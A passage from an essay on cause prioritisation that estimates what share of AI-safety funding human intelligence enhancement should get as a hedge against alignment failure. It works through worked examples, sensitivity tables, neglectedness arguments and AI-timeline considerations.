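Suppose doubling the funding for one area lowers the risk by 1 percentage point and doubling it for another lowers the risk by 4. The best split is 20% to the first area and 80% to the second. If the first had $10 million and the second $90 million, moving $1 million to the first would lower the risk by 0.14 points, while the cut to the second would raise it by 0.06.

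The argument about cheap problems suits a field with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than the next, and strong enhancement may be such a field. But he expects a similar curve for a single problem of unknown difficulty. If a successful programme could cost anything from $100 million to $100 billion, that range covers about ten doublings of the budget. If each doubling is equally likely to be the one that reaches the goal, each adds about a tenth of the total expected payoff.

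The costs of everything else in AI safety are at least as uncertain. If that range also covers ten doublings, the tenths cancel and the portfolio weight is

weight = *E* / (*E* + *R*)

where *E* is the payoff from enhancement and *R* is the payoff from everything else. *R* means the chance that all other safety work, given enough money, would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

### Three budgets

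If the person with the table above puts *R* at 20%, her weight for enhancement is 0.65 / 20.65, or 3.1%.

A believer in short timelines who expects no halt gets a very different answer, even if he shares her other beliefs, including the 20% yearly risk. If a method is ready in year 10, enhanced researchers have a 0.003% chance of finishing in time, and he would give the hedge less than $4,000 of every $1 billion. That is effectively zero, since it wouldn't pay for one experiment.

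If he doubts his forecast enough to allow a one-in-five chance that the yearly risk is really 2%, his weight rises to 0.9%, or nearly $9 million of every $1 billion.

The third person shares MIRI's pessimism about alignment. She is nearly certain that the AI plan will fail, and she thinks ordinary technical safety work has only a 1% chance of making the difference. Like the first person, she gives a lasting halt a 10% chance. If it comes, she expects enough time in 60% of cases, enhancement to work in 40% of those and a way out in 30% of the rest, which makes 0.72%. Work towards a halt has a payoff of 2% in her view, made up of that same 0.72% plus 1.28% for other good results of a halt. The 0.72% counts towards both because each is nearly useless to her without the other, so extra money for either one makes the rescue more likely. (In a sum of total benefits, it should appear only once.)

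| Beliefs | *E* | *R* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, no halt | 0.00007% | 20% | 0.0004% |
| 10% chance of a lasting halt | 0.65% | 20% | 3.1% |
| Pessimism about alignment | 0.72% | 3% | 19% |

The pessimist is hardly more hopeful about enhancement than the first person, but she gives it six times as much weight because she has so little hope for the alternatives. She would still spend more than half of the budget on getting a halt.

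### Which beliefs matter most

The next table starts from the 3.1% and changes one belief at a time, over a range that reasonable people might defend.

| Belief | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lasting halt | 1% to 30% | 0.3% to 8.9% |
| Payoff from everything else | 40% to 2% | 1.6% to 24% |
| Enhancement works | 10% to 80% | 0.8% to 6.1% |
| Enhanced people find a way out | a third as likely to twice as likely | 1.1% to 6.1% |
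| Enough time under a halt | 15% to 90% | 0.8% to 4.6% |
| AI assistants are untrustworthy or conceptually weak | 10% to 80% in total | 1.9% to 4.8% |
| People notice those two failures | half as often to always | 2.3% to 4.4% |

The chance of a halt makes the largest proportional difference to the hedge's weight, which is highest when hopes for everything else are low. Neither factor is about biology, so two donors who disagree about gene editing may disagree less about the budget than two who agree about the biology but expect different things from governments.

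The chance of the AI plan failing matters so little partly because we changed one belief at a time. Someone who comes to think that AI-assisted alignment will probably fail should usually also expect less from the rest of the safety budget, as the pessimist does, because much of that budget supports the AI plan.

The assumption about doublings matters as much as any number in the table. Cotton-Barratt expects it to break down at the very start and the very end of a field, and he cites research suggesting that young fields follow a square-root curve, on which four times the resources bring twice the results. If every area followed that curve, the best budget shares would be proportional to the squares of the payoffs. The 3.1% would shrink to 0.1%, or to about 1% if everything else consists of ten equally promising areas. Enhancement is a young field and most of AI safety isn't very old either,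 so a careful donor would treat 3% as near the top of what these beliefs support.

### What one donor should do with the number

A weight of 3% applies to the spending of the whole field, not to each donor's. A donor needs to know the gap between the field's actual share and that target. If nobody else funds enhancement, she might reasonably give it half of her money, and if others have already met the target, she should give it nothing.

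Suppose the field spends $500 million a year, another invented figure. The target for enhancement is then about $16 million. If enhancement receives only $4 million, the top of the range planned for this year's only dedicated grant round, the last dollar there does about four times as much good as the last dollar elsewhere. If the embryo-editing company Preventive also spends its $30 million in private money over four years, and all of it helps, the total reaches $11.5 million a year and the advantage falls to 1.4 times. If the total were $20 million, a dollar would do more good elsewhere.

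Deciding which private money to count takes judgement. Most investment in reproductive technology does little for strong enhancement, but a company that learns to make eggs from stem cells could help a great deal, even if it only aims to treat infertility. The donor should count what a project contributes to the missing steps, whatever its owners intend.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend a tenth of its 2026 money on enhancement. That is three times the 3.1%, but it needn't be a mistake, because the fund created its themed rounds partly to support work that its earlier rounds had passed over. One weakness is that the enhancement round's own recommenders judge only the applications to that round. They can find its best projects, but they aren't asked whether the weakest of these is worth more than the best rejected project in the main round. The donor behind both rounds would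 have to make that comparison.

Donors also need to know one another's plans. If five donors see the same $12 million gap and each fills it, enhancement gets an extra $60 million instead of $12 million. The weight is best treated as an average over many years, with low spending now and much more if a halt begins.

### The third person and the 3,000th

Benson-Tilsen asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up enhancement. He blames the imbalance on poor coordination. Donors may be right that another area matters more, but each puts everything into it without checking what the others have done. He has a point, because if everybody agrees that doubling one area does ten times as much good as doubling another, the weaker area gets nothing, when under the rule of equal returns it should get about 9% of the total.

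The same rule applies to his question. If every doubling of staff brings the same benefit, the third person in a field does 1,000 times as much good as the 3,000th person in an equally important one. With the beliefs behind the 3.1%, doubling enhancement is worth about 3.2% as much as doubling everything else, so the third person on enhancement does as much good as 32 people in the 3,000th person's position. With the short-timeline believer's numbers, the 3,000th person on AI safety does about 270 times as much good as the third on enhancement, because enhancement's value is then too low for its neglect to make up the difference.

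The factor of 1,000 also depends heavily on its assumptions. On a square-root curve it would be only 32, and the third person on enhancement would do about as much good as the 3,000th on AI safety. The headcount is doubtful too, because the sciences involved advance without help from people worried about AI. If 300 scientists already work on steps that strong enhancement needs, a newcomer would be the 301st person and do about a third as much good as the 3,000th on AI safety. His best reply would be that hardly any of those scientists work on the most neglected steps, such as moving whole chromosomes between cells. That is a good argument for funding those steps, but a weaker one for funding the field in general.

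Critics can also reply that an area may be neglected because it isn't worth much. If many capable people have considered enhancement and decided against working on it, their choice is evidence against it, but how strong that evidence is depends on their reasons. Benson-Tilsen says that tens of people have told him short timelines are a main reason they think enhancement won't help. A donor who has already allowed for short timelines in her own figures shouldn't lower her estimate again because other people believe in them. Fear for one's reputation isn't evidence about whether the science would work, although reputational damage is a real harm. The donor should worry most about the opinion of a biologist who knows the methods well, isn't afraid of the subject and still thinks the methods will fail.

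### Early worlds and late ones

The question of how to divide money between futures where AI comes early and futures where it comes late is older than the current forecasts. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later, and multiplied three ratios:

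value of early work / value of later work = (chance of early AI / chance of later AI) × (relevance of early work / relevance of later work) × (total resources for later AI / total resources for early AI)

Relevance is included because people have a better idea what will be useful soon than what will be useful in fifty years. The ratio of resources reflects diminishing returns, because other people will have many more years to work on a problem that is decades away. He used the median estimates from colleagues at his institute, which gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Early work came out about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought later AI was more than four times as likely.

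He then tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work and keeps the field permanently larger. This calculation used the past work on each problem instead of the total and gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes later work about one and a half times as valuable. He chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates varied so much that replacing one colleague's with another's could reverse the answer.

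Forecasts have changed a lot since then. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, so he considers such AI more likely than not within 20 years. If the odds of AI within 20 years were even and the other medians from 2015 still held, Cotton-Barratt's first calculation would favour early work by 15 to 1 and the other by 3 to 1.

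That would count heavily against enhancement, the slowest work in the budget, if people could do the work for late worlds later. The factor of ten in the first calculation assumes they can, but no amount of money spent on the germline route in 2045 will produce researchers by 2050. This is the neglectedness argument again, with a better reason to expect the neglect to last.

Cotton-Barratt also noticed that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards. In 2015, he thought this discouraged people from preparing for early AI, but it now seems more likely to discourage them from working on enhancement.

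Ord's main advice is to take seriously the whole range of dates when powerful AI might arrive. His own 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives powerful AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so writing one keeps 80% of its value. Strong germline methods, which have a lag of 24 to 60 years, keep somewhere between a tenth and a half of their value on his figures. He suspects that people already working on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more to have an effect, although, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, he also agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

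A spread as wide as Ord's adds a row to the earlier table. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI stays out of reach for fifty years without any halt, and that the AI plan would later fail in 40% of those futures. As before, enhancement works in 40% of the failures and provides a way out in 30% of those. Nobody has to notice a failure first, because the enhanced researchers would already be at work. The new row comes to 0.96%. After shrinking the other rows by a fifth to make room for it, the weight rises from 3.1% to about 7%. Slow progress can therefore support the hedge just as a halt can, and on these numbers a donor who thinks only about treaties will miss more than half of the hedge's value.

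However, Forethought warns that late worlds may be worth less even if people survive the arrival of AI. Its two estimators think a future in which full automation of AI research comes in 2035 is 55% to 90% more valuable than one in which it comes in 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. That discount would cut the new row by a third to a half. They admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so I wouldn't let this decide the budget. They also advise funders trying to prevent an AI takeover to concentrate on dates near 2035, which is a bigger problem for enhancement because even the fastest adult method probably won't have produced a useful researcher by then.

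### The case for spending nothing

If enhancement deserves only a very small share of a fund's budget, the fund may be right to spend nothing on it, because projects need a minimum amount of money to make progress and the people who run the fund have limited attention. For example, if the right share is 0.2% of the budget but judging enhancement proposals takes a tenth of the board's time, the board should leave them to someone else.

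The formula also assumes that enhancement never does harm. In the 3.1% case, enhanced people arrive in time in 2.4% of all futures and rescue about 27% of those. If they ruined as many futures that would otherwise have gone well, for instance by building the AI that others had agreed not to build, the net payoff would be zero. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists enough ways enhanced people could do such harm that a sensible person could believe it would cancel the benefit.

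Harm to the halt itself would be even easier to cause. Suppose a lasting halt prevents catastrophe half of the time, by whatever route. If quarrels over enhancement lowered the chance of a halt from 10% to 8.7%, they would cancel the whole 0.65%. An effect that small would not show up in any poll or diplomatic record. Defenders of enhancement can answer that an effect in the other direction would be just as hard to detect. Still, anyone who thinks the harm is more likely than the help should give enhancement no funding, however neglected it is.

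People who think it is wrong to design a child for a purpose will not fund the germline route, whatever its odds of success, but they could still fund methods that enhance adults. If those methods have a one-in-ten chance of working well enough, the beliefs that led to the 3.1% figure would justify spending 0.8% of the budget on them.
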